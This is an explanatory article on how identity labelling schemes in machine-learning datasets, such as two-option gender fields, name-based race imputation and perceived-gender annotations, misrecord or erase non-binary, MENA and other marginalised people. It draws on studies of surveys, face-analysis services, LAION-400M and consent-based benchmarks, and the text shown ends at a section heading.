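# How labelling schemes with no option for a person's identity erase marginalised groups from training data

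## How people disappear when no answer fits them

A machine-learning system learns from examples called training data. A speech recogniser might learn from thousands of recordings, each paired with a transcript, and a photo-sorting system might learn from images paired with tags. These transcripts and tags are labels. Many datasets also label the gender, race or sexual orientation, for example, of the people who spoke, wrote or appear in the examples. Developers use these identity labels to train systems that predict such attributes and to check whether a system works equally well for different groups (disaggregated evaluation).

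A labelling scheme is the set of questions, answer options, instructions and processing rules that produces the labels. Schemes often rely on closed questions, which accept only answers from a fixed list. Software can count these answers, but the list also determines in advance how people can be recorded.

Suppose a company wants voice recordings to train a speech recogniser, and asks each volunteer to fill in a short form before reading some sentences aloud:

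> Age group: 18–29 / 30–49 / 50 or over
>
> Gender: male / female

A non-binary volunteer, someone whose gender falls outside male and female, reaches the second line and finds no true answer.

The company could get its gender label without asking the volunteer. *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness* (Andrus and Villeneuve, 2022) distinguishes three kinds of identity label. The volunteer can give a self-reported label, an annotator (a person who labels data for a project) can listen to the recording and give a perceived label, or a statistical model can estimate an imputed label from the voice or a first name. According to the paper, self-reported labels are probably the most accurate but also the sparsest, because many people will not share sensitive details without a good reason. Annotators fill more of the gaps but make many more mistakes. Models have similar strengths and weaknesses,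 and cost less at scale. Annotators cannot judge some attributes at all. For example, nobody can tell a person's sexuality from a photograph of their face.

Annotators, models and respondents can all be given the same two options, "male" and "female". An annotator or model must assign one of them to every voice, without the speaker there to object. Respondents have slightly more freedom because they answer for themselves.

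### What a respondent can do

Five responses are open to the volunteer, though two of them depend on the company having added an "other" option or a text box.

| Response | What the dataset holds | What a later user can tell |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the nearest option | "female" | Nothing; the entry looks like every other "female" |
| Pick a residual category | "other" | Someone did not fit the list, but not how |
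| Skip the question | A blank | An answer is missing, but not why |
| Write something in | "non-binary" | The person's own answer, while the original text survives |
| Leave | No entry at all | Nothing, unless the company logged abandoned forms |

An individual record doesn't show whether someone settled for the nearest option, so the evidence has to come from comparing people who saw different lists. Young, Bover Manderski and colleagues (2021) made that comparison in *Examining the Impact of Question Construction on Reporting of Sexual Identity*, with 1,254 people aged 18 to 21 in New Jersey. They randomly gave 612 of them a question with three options: straight, gay or lesbian, and bisexual. The other 642 saw a longer list, which added queer, asexual, pansexual, "questioning/not sure" and a write-in. On the longer list, 77 people (12%) chose an option that the short one lacked. Because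 assignment was random, a similar share of the short-list group would probably have done the same, yet only 1.5% of that group skipped the question, so most of those people must have picked one of the three options.

Subtracting one set of answers from the other gives a rough idea of where they went. On the short list, the share of straight respondents was 3.7 percentage points higher, the bisexual share 4.6 points and the gay or lesbian share 2.3 points. Among women, 6.6% were recorded as gay or lesbian on the short list and 2.1% on the long one. These groups are small, however, and among men the difference ran the other way, with 8.4% on the short list and 11.4% on the long one. The two questions also opened with different wording, so the options may not explain all of the difference. Still, the women's figures suggest that reassignment, which means recording a person under a category they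 did not choose, affects listed groups too. It moves people from an unlisted group into a listed one, which makes the "gay or lesbian" label a worse guide to gay and lesbian women.

Some people knowingly give a false answer when no option fits them. *Revisiting Gendered Web Forms* (Scheuerman, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) asked 350 people, 212 of them non-binary, to judge five versions of a gender question while imagining they had met the forms at a doctor's office, on a social media site or on a dating app. One participant, describing a site they really wanted to get into, wrote, "I would just lie about my gender on the form."

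Adding "other" gives people whom no listed option fits something true to tick, and it keeps more of them in the data. When a mandatory form on the dating app offered only "male" and "female", 78% of non-binary participants refused it, compared with 45% when it included "other". At the doctor's office, refusals fell from 21% to none. Many still disliked the option. One complained that it puts every unlisted gender into a single group and produces "an island of misfit toys effect". The resulting data also combines these genders into one category.

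The idea that these leftovers deserve study in their own right comes largely from Susan Leigh Star and Geoffrey Bowker, two scholars of information systems. In *Enacting silence*, Star and Bowker (2007) define residual categories as those that a given classification system cannot formally represent. Any attempt to classify people seems to produce such a category, and it can be useful. A doctor unsure of a cause of death does less damage with a vague code than with a precise wrong one. Residual categories become a problem when nobody examines who is in them. In *Residual Categories*, Star (2010) lists common codes such as "refused to answer", "not stated", "response unidentifiable" and "none of the above", and argues that each covers people with little in common. People may refuse to answer because they are afraid, because surveys annoy them, or because the question makes no sense to them.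 Who ends up in a residual category also depends on a rule that somebody chose. When Star wrote, the occupational classification of Australia and New Zealand had 77 "not elsewhere classified" codes for jobs with too few holders to list, and Star points out that such a rule puts the prime minister in a residual category.

Skipping the question is easier to spot than reassignment. In the New Jersey experiment, nine people skipped the short list and one skipped the long one. The odds of skipping were about ten times higher on the short list, but with so few cases the plausible range runs from barely higher to 76 times higher. A blank does not necessarily mean that the person did not fit the options. Heinz, Költő and colleagues (2023) tested that interpretation in *Are You a Boy or a Girl?*, using a health survey that asked the title's question of 54,833 pupils aged 11 to 18 in six European countries.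 Only 366 left it blank. They reasoned that a pupil afraid of being identified would also hide their age, whereas one who objected to the gender question would have no reason to. Of the 366, 240 pupils (0.4% of everyone surveyed) gave their age but not their gender.

Some of their findings fit the idea that these pupils were gender-nonconforming. The pattern became more common with age, and 4.7% of the 240 rated their health as poor, against 1.7% of pupils who answered both questions. Other studies report worse health among gender-diverse teenagers, but they also report more bullying, and here the difference in bullying was not statistically significant. The 240 also skipped more of the survey's other questions, 3.2 on average against 2.1, so a few may just have been careless, but nobody asked them why they left the answer blank. Counting blanks probably misses many gender-nonconforming pupils.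 In a Spanish survey that Heinz and colleagues cite, 1.1% of 15- to 18-year-olds identified as neither a boy nor a girl. If the six countries are at all similar, a good number of such pupils ticked "boy" or "girl".

Any analysis that splits results by gender drops these pupils and their health problems, because their gender is blank. Data workers also often fill gaps with estimated values so that their software will run. Muller and Strohmayer (2022) point out in *Forgetting Practices in the Data Sciences* that the next person to receive the dataset cannot tell which values were originally missing. Keeping a marker of which entries are estimates prevents this. Some blanks are deliberate, and Jungs de Almeida, Klein and D'Ignazio, in *Missing Data*, describe marginalised groups that withhold information to protect themselves from institutions. Filling the gap in such cases overrides their decision.

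A write-in option records the most about people whom the listed options don't fit. It can capture an identity that the designers had not thought of, such as "bigender", the example given in the tutorial *Sexual Orientation and Gender Identity (SOGI)*. It can also show why someone chose none of the listed options, for instance that they use no label. However, *Ten simple rules for queer data collection and analysis by STEM researchers* warns of more invalid answers, possibly fewer completed forms, and extra hours of analysis.

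Invalid answers seem to be a bigger problem with some respondents than with others. In *How to Do Better with Gender on Surveys*, Spiel, Haimson and Lottridge recall an earlier project with an open gender field. Users of the blogging site Tumblr described themselves with enthusiasm, while hundreds of fantasy football players replied with hostility, including personal attacks on the researchers. In a large Dutch population study, *Mapping diversity in gender identity and gender roles across sex and age*, only a small minority used the text field to joke or protest, and 0.6% left the gender item blank. But even a few joke answers can distort the data on a very small group, so someone has to read the answers. A genuine answer can disappear at this stage if whoever cleans the data merges it into a larger category.

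Of the ways people respond to a form with no answer that fits them, leaving is the hardest to detect in the resulting dataset. Faced with a mandatory choice of "male" or "female", 21% of the non-binary participants in the study by Scheuerman and colleagues would have refused to fill in the form to see a doctor, 51% to join a social media site and 78% to use a dating app. The scenarios were imaginary and many participants came from online trans communities, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. The overall pattern, that people put up with a bad form when they need the service, is more believable. A volunteer for the voice project needs nothing from the company and can close the page. The company could not detect this from the finished dataset, but it could log where people abandon the form or compare its volunteers with a survey that offered more options.

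### Too few, wrongly labelled, or impossible to record

Suppose a developer searches the finished voice dataset for non-binary speakers and finds hardly any. Three faults could be responsible, and each needs a different fix.

A group may be too small in the sample even when its members are labelled correctly. For example, a form may have a non-binary option that only four of a thousand speakers choose. Andrus and Villeneuve treat such under-representation as a standard reason to expect that a system will work less well for a group. Recruiting more people from the group helps to correct this.

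Or the group may be in the data under the wrong label. The scheme includes "non-binary", but annotators labelled speakers by ear and marked non-binary speakers as male or female. Recruiting more non-binary speakers would only add more errors. The company needs to ask speakers how they identify, or at least stop presenting an annotator's impression as the speaker's identity.

The two-option form cannot represent non-binary people. If the company recruited 500 non-binary volunteers and all of them completed the form, it would have 500 more recordings labelled "male" or "female". Even the most careful annotator could not label these recordings correctly, because the scheme has no correct option.

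These faults overlap in practice. A scheme with no place for a group produces wrong labels, and may drive people away until the group really is too small in the data. To tell the faults apart, a developer has to read the form and the annotation instructions and find out who supplied the labels, because counting the entries in the gender column won't show the difference.

### A definition of erasure

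Researchers often call this kind of disappearance erasure, and they have used the word loosely. Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP*, reviewed its use in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language. They found that existing definitions tended to be either too broad to measure or tied to one setting. Their own definition has six parts. Erasure occurs when an object of analysis, which ought to reflect some base knowledge, de-emphasises a target in comparison with an alternative that would do less to reproduce certain background conditions. The two-option gender field makes this less abstract:

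| Part | What it means | In the voice dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Who or what loses visibility | The gender of non-binary volunteers |
| Object of analysis | Where one looks for the loss | The gender column |
| Background conditions | Harmful patterns that ought not to continue | A long history of forms and official records that recognise only two genders |
| Base knowledge | What the object ought to reflect | The gender of each person who volunteered |
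| Alternative | A version that continues those patterns less | The same column with a non-binary option and a text box |
| De-emphasis | How the loss shows up in the comparison | "Female" or "male" where the alternative would hold "non-binary" |

Liu and colleagues wrote the definition for the outputs of language systems. One of their examples, a program that extracts personal information and can only classify people as one of two genders, is close to this case. They mention that others might examine the annotation of training data in the same way, but they did not try it. Applying the six parts to a dataset therefore extends their work. This seems natural, since labels, like a system's output, are supposed to reflect something about the people they describe.

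Base knowledge limits what counts as erasure. A summary of a news article does not erase anyone's nationality if the article never mentioned it. Similarly, a voice dataset with no gender column does not misstate anyone's gender, though nobody can use it to check how well the recogniser works for each gender. The two-option column is worse in one respect, because it is presented as covering everybody.

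The background conditions also narrow the definition. The age question on the company's form loses information too, by grouping a 19-year-old with a 28-year-old. Few people would call that erasure, because institutions have no history of denying that 19-year-olds exist. Without this part of the definition, every rounded number would count as erasure. This part also makes the definition explicitly depend on judgement, so people who disagree about which patterns are harmful will disagree about which columns cause erasure.

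A designer's biggest decision is which alternative to use for comparison. Liu and colleagues allow comparison with an output that the system could never produce. That is useful to a critic, but someone designing a form gets more from an alternative that the project could actually collect, store and protect. By this standard, a longer list of options is not automatically better. If a hostile authority could obtain the voice dataset, an accurate "non-binary" label might expose the people it was meant to make visible.

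## Deciding what to record about identity, and who supplies it

An accurate label can put a person at risk, so a designer has to decide whether to ask for one before deciding how to word the question. The voice company could delete its gender question. No volunteer would then have to choose between two wrong answers, but the company would struggle to find out whether its product failed non-binary speakers more often than others.

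### Whether to record identity at all

Nobody can compare groups without some idea of who belongs to them. In *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements*, Dong and Wang (2026) give the example of the US gender pay gap. Calculating that women earned 85% of what men earned in 2024 required data on workers' genders. Missing labels can also hide harm while it is happening. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention asked for the race of everyone treated for symptoms, but state and local authorities often left it out. According to Andrus and Villeneuve, this largely obscured how vulnerable Black, Indigenous and Latino communities were until the data improved.

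Deleting the identity column does not make a system treat people equally, because a model can use patterns in other information to separate the same groups. Andrus and Villeneuve note that systems built this way have often been as discriminatory as what they replaced. They describe a familiar cycle in which a company releases a system, individuals report something egregious, and the company fixes only that fault. This process probably leaves subtler problems undetected.

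Recording identity also creates a risk of exposure. *Fairness for Unobserved Characteristics* (Tomasev, McKee and colleagues, 2021) lists the harms that can follow when somebody reveals a person's sexual orientation or gender identity without consent, from lost jobs and schooling to torture and killing. In many countries that punish homosexuality, the authorities already use social media and dating apps to locate or entrap people. Removing names from a dataset gives limited protection, since someone may still be able to identify people from the rest of their records.

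A promise about how an organisation will use the data may not last, either. In 2019 the US government developed a tool called PATTERN, trained on demographic data and criminal histories, to assess prisoners' risk of reoffending. In March 2020 the Bureau of Prisons was told to use it also in deciding which prisoners to move to home confinement during the pandemic. Even attempts to represent people better can become intrusive. Andrews, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Ethical Considerations for Responsible Data Curation*, mention an effort to correct racial bias in image data that involved soliciting homeless people of colour.

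A database column usually holds one answer, given once, but some people's gender or sexuality changes, and some multiracial people describe themselves differently in different settings. Andrus and Villeneuve recommend that anyone who collects such data over a long period should at least let people update it. This helps with outdated answers, but not with people's objections to having a fixed category at all.

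The strength of these objections depends on how the label is used. They are weakest when a small team uses it to check a system that already affects people's lives, publishes results only for groups, and has the power to act on a bad result. Dong and Wang argue that even a valid measurement may bring no real benefit if it leads to no awareness or action. The objections are strongest when the label determines how a system treats an individual, or when developers use it to train a model to predict the same attribute in strangers.

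This favours asking about gender only in the voice company's test set, the recordings it holds back to measure performance. The company could explain the purpose properly to a few hundred volunteers and leave the question off everyone else's form. It would be unable to check who is in its training recordings, but that seems acceptable if the test can still reveal poor performance.

Some questions about bias can be answered without labelling real people. Bogen (2024), in the Center for Democracy & Technology guide *Navigating Demographic Measurement for Fairness and Equity*, distinguishes bias affecting people from bias in how a system handles representations of people. For instance, an auditor can test CV-screening software by submitting fictional applicants whose names are common in different communities. Interviews with users can also reveal problems that no demographic column in a dataset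 would have captured. These methods cannot produce an error rate for non-binary speakers, but they may show whether that figure is worth the risk of collecting the labels needed to calculate it.

### Self-reported, perceived, legal and imputed labels

If the company does want a label, it has to choose a source. Besides the self-reported, perceived and imputed labels already described, it could use the legal label, copied from an identity document or official register. These labels measure different things, so which is most accurate depends on what the company wants to know. Self-report is the most accurate for knowing how people identify, but it may not be for other aims.

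| Label | What it measures | A question it suits | Where it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reported | How a person classifies themselves on a given form | Does the recogniser work as well for non-binary speakers? | Discrimination that follows from what strangers assume |
| Perceived | How particular observers read a face, voice or name | Do interviewers prefer candidates they take to be white men? | How the person identifies |
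| Legal | What an authority has on file | Do identity checks fail more often when a document and a person's appearance conflict? | Anyone the authority does not recognise |
| Imputed | A statistical guess at one of the other three | Did a lender that never asked about race charge Black borrowers more? | Individuals, and groups missing from the source data |

A person's recorded race can depend on who supplies it and what they are asked. Andrus and Villeneuve draw on the sociologist Wendy Roth, who distinguishes, among other things, the race a person identifies with, the box they tick on an official form, the race others take them to be, and the race they believe others see. Observers may also change their minds once they hear an accent or a surname. A man who ticks "multiracial" but whom the police take to be Black has two correct labels. A study of racial profiling needs the race the officers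 perceived, because using only his ticked box could miss the discrimination. Public health statistics would normally use his own answer.

The right gender label can change during a single hiring process. Dong and Wang point out that a recruiter reading a CV reacts to a name, while an interviewer reacts to a person in the room. A woman called Alex might be taken for a man at the first stage but not at the second. Anyone recording a perceived label therefore has to say whose perception it was and what information they had. Dong and Wang suggest asking recruiters how they read the names on CVs. A general list of "male" and "female" names would not measure those recruiters' perceptions.

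Legal labels depend on the rules of the place that issued them. *How We've Taught Algorithms to See Identity* (Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues, 2020) reported that some US states at the time allowed non-binary markers on birth certificates or driving licences, while others made it impossible to change a marker at all. So two people with the same identity could have different legal labels if they came from different states. The legal label is therefore a poor substitute for self-report, but it is the right label for studying what happens to people whose documents don't match their identity.

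Mixing these sources under one heading makes a dataset's labels ambiguous. Dong and Wang criticise merging a list of names linked to sex assigned at birth with a list linked to self-reported gender. After the merger, "female" has two meanings, and nobody can tell which one applies to a given row.

### What face-analysis services and image databases recorded

Commercial face-analysis software has presented perceived gender as if it were a person's actual gender. *How Computers See Gender*, a 2019 paper by Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker, examined ten services that companies could rent to analyse photographs. Every gender classifier it found had exactly two possible answers, usually "male" and "female". There was no third answer even when the scores were nearly equal. Clarifai's system labelled a photo of a young woman beside a statue as female, with scores of 0.500002 for female and 0.49997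 for male.

They then tested four of the services on 2,450 public Instagram photos, 350 for each of seven hashtags that people had used to name their own gender. Each photo showed one clear, mostly unobstructed face. The researchers counted "male" as correct for #man and #transman, and "female" as correct for #woman and #transwoman.

| Service | #woman | #man | #transwoman | #transman | #nonbinary, #genderqueer, #agender |
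|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 99.4% | 95.4% | 90.6% | 61.7% | 0% |
| Clarifai | 95.1% | 98.3% | 77.4% | 76.0% | 0% |
| IBM | 98.6% | 97.4% | 94.3% | 71.4% | 0% |
| Microsoft | 100.0% | 99.4% | 87.1% | 72.8% | 0% |
| Average | 98.3% | 97.6% | 87.3% | 70.5% | 0% |

Scheuerman and colleagues assigned the zeros by reasoning rather than measurement, because a service that can return only "male" or "female" gets every non-binary person wrong whatever the photo looks like. Amazon's service labelled 134 of the 350 trans men as female, a failure that training on more varied photographs of men might have reduced. More photographs could not have raised the zeros, just as more volunteers could not fix the two-option form. Even with a longer list of answers, software would be guessing at something that a face may not show.

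The exact percentages for the other groups may be unreliable. People who tag a selfie with their gender are not a random sample, many used more than one tag, and #man surely included some trans men. The published count for women on Microsoft's service also adds up to 100 photos instead of 350, which may be a misprint. But these problems don't easily explain a gap of 27 percentage points between #man and #transman. The researchers' suggestion that the training data lacked trans people is plausible, though they could not see that data.

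They also faced the risks of recording identity themselves. They had not asked the Instagram users for permission. They avoided services that might keep the photos, paraphrased captions so that nobody could search for them, and destroyed the image files after the analysis.

The companies have since changed some of these products. Google, whose image-labelling service tagged people with words such as "lady", told developers in February 2020 that it would stop using "man" and "woman" as labels because appearance does not reveal gender. IBM announced in June 2020 that it no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition or analysis software. Microsoft said in June 2022 that it would retire the features of its face service that inferred gender, age and emotional state. Quaresmini and Zanotti (2025), in *Fairness Through Feedback*, still call gender classification a standard feature of commercial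 systems, but they cite a 2020 paper, which is weak evidence about today's products.

Quaresmini and Zanotti propose letting people correct the label a system gives them. This could help a trans man labelled as a woman, but it would help a non-binary person only if the system accepted a label that it could not previously assign. Someone whose photo a company has scraped from the web may never learn that they have been labelled.

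In a 2020 study, Scheuerman and colleagues examined the image databases that researchers use to build and test facial analysis systems. They collected 277 papers on facial analysis published between 2014 and 2019, traced the databases mentioned in them, and read the documentation of 92 image databases. Of these, 34 had no information about race or gender, 25 gave only overall figures for the people in them, and 33 labelled each image for gender. Of those 33, 15 also labelled race.

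The documentation rarely explained where these labels came from. Only four of the 33 databases with gender labels described how the labels were assigned, and only two of those four gave a source for their definition of gender. Six of the 15 databases with race labels described the process. Some of the missing explanations may be due to poor record-keeping, and a few creators may have asked the people in the photos. But a later user cannot know whether "female" was a person's own answer, an entry in a public record or a student's guess.

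Race categories varied widely between databases. One had only "Caucasian" and "Moroccan", another "White", "Asian", "Black" and "Indian". Gender almost always had two values, although one database left 5% of its images as "unsure", and another paired "male" with "attractive woman". The creators of the MORPH database explained how they relabelled 33 people whose images carried conflicting race labels. They took a majority vote or judged by eye, although the people in the photos could presumably have told them easily. When the creators found it hard to guess, for instance because someone was of mixed race, they labelled all of that person's images "Other".

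### Estimating race or gender from names

Organisations often infer people's identity because they are not allowed to ask. Dong and Wang note that US credit law originally restricted lenders from collecting demographic data, on the theory that a lender who did not know an applicant's race could not deliberately discriminate. This also made it hard to find out whether lenders were treating groups differently anyway.

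A method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG, fills this gap with two sets of published statistics. One gives the racial make-up of people with each common surname. The other shows where each racial group lives. The method combines them as follows:

> P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(place | race)

The formula starts with the racial mix of everyone with the surname, then raises the share of groups more likely to live in that place and lowers the rest. The ∝ means that the results still need rescaling to add up to 100%.

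Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of people with a certain surname are White, 30% are Black and 10% are Asian American or Pacific Islander. A borrower with this surname lives in a neighbourhood that is home to 1 in every 100,000 White Americans, 6 in every 100,000 Black Americans and 2 in every 100,000 Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders. Multiplying each group's surname percentage by its neighbourhood figure gives 60, 180 and 20, which rescale to 23%, 69% and 8%. Based on surname alone, the borrower was most likely White, but adding the address makes Black the most likely group. The calculation assumes that surname and neighbourhood are unrelated within a racial group, which will be wrong for, say, an extended family that settled on the same few streets.

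BISG can only assign probabilities to the groups in its tables. A group missing from them gets a probability of zero, whatever the person's address. BISG uses six census categories, and it cannot separate Asian Americans from Pacific Islanders, or distinguish populations within either group, because one category covers them all. Andrus and Villeneuve point out that health and education researchers have tried hard to separate these populations because the combined figure hides disadvantaged groups. Similarly, BISG represents a borrower who would have written in their own answer on a form as a mixture of the listed groups.

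Reassignment gets worse if an analyst then records each person under the most probable category. For the borrower above, the analyst would write "Black" and discard the 31% chance of being something else. Dong and Wang recommend keeping the probabilities and adding them up across many people. This tends to bring the totals closer to what self-reported data would show, provided the probabilities are well calibrated (of all the people given a 69% chance of being Black, about 69% are).

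In 2013 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used race imputed this way to detect disparities in car loans. Critics from industry and politics attacked the method as statistically invalid, and Dong and Wang suspect that some of them mainly wanted to weaken the regulator. The method's inventors designed it to study inequality in healthcare, but an advertiser could use it to target individuals.

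Gender imputation from first names works similarly, often using lists of babies' names that record sex at birth. These lists have only two categories, so a non-binary adult is labelled as probably male or probably female. The label also depends on where the names come from. "Juan" is a man's name in Spanish, but also the romanised form of a Chinese character common in women's names.

### When a guessed gender can still measure a disparity

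Dong and Wang try to settle a disagreement among fairness researchers, some of whom argue that predicting a person's gender is wrong, while others use predicted gender to expose sexism. Dong and Wang think both sides have a point because they are talking about different things. In their terms, a gender prediction is illegitimate if it restricts people's ability to determine their own gender, and they hold that every gender prediction does this to some degree. The validity of a measurement is a separate matter, which depends on how well it captures what a researcher claims to measure.

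They then borrow the writer Julia Serano's distinction between traditional sexism, which targets women and femininity, and oppositional sexism, which targets people who depart from gender norms, including transgender and non-binary people. Much traditional sexism depends on appearances. For example, a non-binary person whom a street harasser takes for a woman may suffer the same abuse as a woman. For this kind of discrimination, a guess at how others perceive someone may be more relevant than the person's own answer. But such guesses misgender people and cannot be used to detect most of the harm done to those outside the two categories.

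A made-up company can be used to test both halves of the argument. It employs 500 men who earn $100 a day on average, 490 women who earn $85 and 10 non-binary people who earn $70. An analyst imputes gender from first names, which classifies every man and woman correctly but counts five of the non-binary staff as men and five as women. Women now appear to earn 85.1% of what men earn, very close to the true figure of 85%. But the worst-paid group in the company is missing from the results, and nothing in the output shows that it has been left out.

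But the method gives this good result only if it classifies women and men correctly. If it also puts a tenth of the women among the men and a tenth of the men among the women, women appear to earn about 88% of what men earn, which hides a fifth of the pay gap. Errors may also be more common for some women than for others. Quaresmini and Zanotti cite a test by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru in which commercial face classifiers got the gender of dark-skinned women wrong up to 34.7% of the time, compared with 0.8% for light-skinned men. An audit built on such a classifier might measure sexism against Black women much less accurately than sexism against white women.

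The division between the two kinds of sexism is less sharp than Dong and Wang's main claim suggests. Trans women experience traditional sexism too, as Dong and Wang stress, but in the 2019 test the services labelled about 13% of trans women male. Imputation may therefore undercount some of the people it is supposed to serve. Dong and Wang also allow that a method designed to detect gender-nonconforming appearance could pick up some oppositional sexism, since people who look nonconforming can suffer for it whatever their identity. The central argument still holds, but only for audits that check their error rates against self-reported data or against real observers' judgements, depending on what they are meant to measure.

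Dong and Wang would accept even a valid imputation only if it brings a benefit that no reasonable alternative could, and only if the researcher predicts something narrow, such as "perceived gender based on a CV", and reports totals instead of individual results. By this test, the invented company should not have imputed anything, because it could have asked its staff.

### The LAION-400M annotations

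Asking people how they identify is much harder when they are strangers in photographs from across the web. LAION-400M is a public collection of about 400 million captioned images, used to train models that recognise or generate pictures. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) investigated how much of the bias in such models comes from the data, so they needed to know who was in the pictures. Software drew 276.8 million boxes around people. The researchers discarded boxes too small to judge and labelled each of the remaining 199.9 million with a perceived gender and a perceived race or ethnicity.

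There were too many boxes for people to label, so the researchers had three existing AI models sort a sample of three million into "female", "male", "mixed" (people of different genders in the same box) and "unclear" (no visible person or no gender cues). They picked 100,000 of these, mostly ones on which all three models agreed, and used them to train and test a faster classifier, which then labelled the whole collection. The classifier matched the agreed label on 97.2% of the test images. This is less impressive than it sounds, because people whose appearance led the three models to choose different labels had little chance of being included in the test.

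Two human annotators also checked 648 images. The classifier never labelled anyone male if they had labelled that person female, or the reverse. Race was harder to label consistently: on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, the classifier scored 0.638 against the annotators, who scored only 0.654 against each other.

The labels did reveal imbalances in the data. About 42% of the boxes contained someone perceived as a man and 35% someone perceived as a woman. Images with crime-related words in their captions showed men 57% more often than the overall figures would predict, and people perceived as Middle Eastern about three times as often. Counts of how often a word appeared alongside women or men also predicted 60–70% of the variation in gender bias across words in models trained on this or similar data.

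These findings fit Dong and Wang's case for imputation rather well. A model trained on web images learns from how people look and what the captions say, so perceived gender is what matters, and the results describe totals. The scale also helped, because many of the words appeared only a few hundred times in the whole collection and a small sample would have missed them.

Girrbach and colleagues give two reasons for using only two gender labels. The first is that pictures show how people present themselves and cannot reveal a non-binary identity. This reason is strong, because an annotator who ticked "non-binary" for a stranger would be recording a stereotype. The second is that existing models rarely use the label "nonbinary", and human annotators of another image dataset used it for fewer than 1% of people. This reason is weaker, because the label could be rare either because non-binary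 people are rare or because annotators and models fail to recognise them. The researchers admit that their choice "contributes to the broader erasure of non-binary individuals within AI datasets and models".

The researchers could not have asked 200 million strangers how they identify, but they might have added a category for people whose appearance reads as neither clearly male nor clearly female. Such a person now goes into "male", "female" or "unclear", and "unclear" also includes people hidden behind furniture. The researchers could also have made more use of the captions, where people sometimes name their own identities. Other researchers had already searched the LAION-400M captions for queer identity terms and studied how often these appeared with sexualised content. Such a search finds only people whose captions contain those terms, but it can detect a harm that the gender labels cannot.

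Wording and access matter as well. Girrbach and colleagues call their labels "perceived" and rule out their use for surveillance or profiling, but when they report results they drop the qualification and write that the boxes "depict men" and "depict women". They release the gender and race labels, and the classifiers that produced them, only on request and under terms of use. This is safer than open publication, but it still gives others a set of guesses about individual people when the published findings needed only totals.

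### What self-report and consent cost

Sony AI took the opposite approach with its Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark, released in November 2025. Its researchers had laid out much of the reasoning two years earlier, when Andrews and colleagues objected that existing datasets relied on inferred attributes, which add the annotators' biases and can hurt people when they are wrong. They wanted every person in an image to agree to its use, describe themselves, and have an easy way to withdraw.

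Sony AI's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) contains 10,318 images of 1,981 paid participants from 81 countries, according to Particle.news' *Sony AI Releases Consent-Based Global Image Benchmark to Audit Bias*. Participants reported their own age, pronouns and ancestry, and can have their images removed. Hutiri and Hoag (2025), in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet*, state that the benchmark is meant to evaluate how fair and robust computer vision systems are. The argument for recording identity is strongest for this use.

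When people answer the ancestry question themselves, they can record mixed ancestry. The supplement to *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) lists broad regions such as Africa and Asia, each divided into smaller ones such as Eastern Africa or Southern Asia. Participants had to name a region but could leave out the smaller area, and they could choose several. Someone with a Nigerian mother and a Korean father can give both, whereas the creators of MORPH might have labelled every photo of them "Other". Ancestry is not the same as race, though, so a test of how a system treats people whom others see as Black would need a further label.

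Pronouns are also an imperfect guide to gender. They show how people want others to refer to them, which is useful to know and fairly easy to ask about. But some non-binary people use "she" or "he", so a comparison by pronoun would count them with women or men.

Sony AI spent three years on the project, according to its own account, *The FHIBE Team* (2025), and Nature Asia reports that the creators acknowledge the work was challenging and expensive. The resulting benchmark is tiny by the standards of web data. The LAION-400M project labelled about 19,000 times as many boxes as the benchmark has images.

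A sample of 1,981 people is plenty for checking a system on large groups, but it can be too few for small ones. If one participant in a hundred used "they", there would be about 20 of them. If a system worked for 18 of those 20, its true success rate for people who use "they" could plausibly lie anywhere from 68% to 99%, which is too wide a range to tell a good system from a poor one. To narrow it, the organisers would have to deliberately recruit more people who use "they", and find, inform and pay each of them.

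## Writing the answer options

Even when people are asked how they identify, a designer still decides which answers they can give. The best experimental evidence on the effect of one missing option comes from the 2015 National Content Test, in which the US Census Bureau tested versions of its race question on a nationally representative sample of about 1.2 million households. Bentley and Jones (2017), who led the research, explained the results in a recorded briefing. Half of the designs had a box for "Middle Eastern or North African" (MENA), and the other half followed the federal rules of the time, which classified MENA people as White.

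### What one missing box did

Nearly 80% of MENA respondents used the box when they had it. Without it, about 85% of MENA answers appeared under White. The results differed between groups:

| Group | Form without a MENA box | Form with a MENA box |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian | About 80% under White | 85% under MENA |
| Algerian | Over 96% under White | Over 80% under MENA |
| Armenian | About 90% under White | About 70% under White, the rest under MENA and other categories |
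| Somali | About 98% under Black | 94% under Black |

The Iranian and Algerian figures show reassignment on a large scale. However, the box was not the only difference between the two kinds of form. The forms without it listed "Lebanese" and "Egyptian" as examples of White, so a Lebanese American who ticked White was following directions. The Iranian and Algerian results are better evidence because neither group was listed as an example of White, although the examples probably suggested that the Bureau expected them to choose it. The Somali result is also weak evidence, because the forms listed "Somali" as an example under Black and few Somalis had reason to look elsewhere.

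The 80% figure also covers only people who gave a MENA answer somewhere on the form. When the Bureau interviewed some respondents again, it found a small number who now identified as MENA but had not done so anywhere on the original form, even though it had a MENA box. Bentley and Jones suggest that the term was unfamiliar, or that people with mixed backgrounds describe themselves differently at different times. Only 51.9% of the sample responded to the test, according to the briefing slides, Jones and Bentley (2017), *Overview of 2015 National Content Test Analysis Report on Race & Ethnicity*.

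People can miss a box that fits them. In interviews by the National Center for Health Statistics, 89 people answered a race question that included a Middle Eastern or North African (MENA) box, then explained their answers. Willson and Dunston report in *Cognitive Interview Evaluation of the Revised Race Question* that one man was so used to having no such option that he overlooked it, marked "White" and started complaining that White was wrong for him. He changed his answer when the interviewer pointed to the box. An Iranian American woman had already written "Persian" under White before she noticed the MENA box.

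The same 89 people had first filled in a standard form without a MENA box. On that form 44 of them ticked White, and on the new one 25 did. The researchers had deliberately recruited people with MENA backgrounds, so the size of the drop can't be generalised to the whole country. But individuals still changed their recorded race within an hour because the list of options had changed.

### An option in the wrong question

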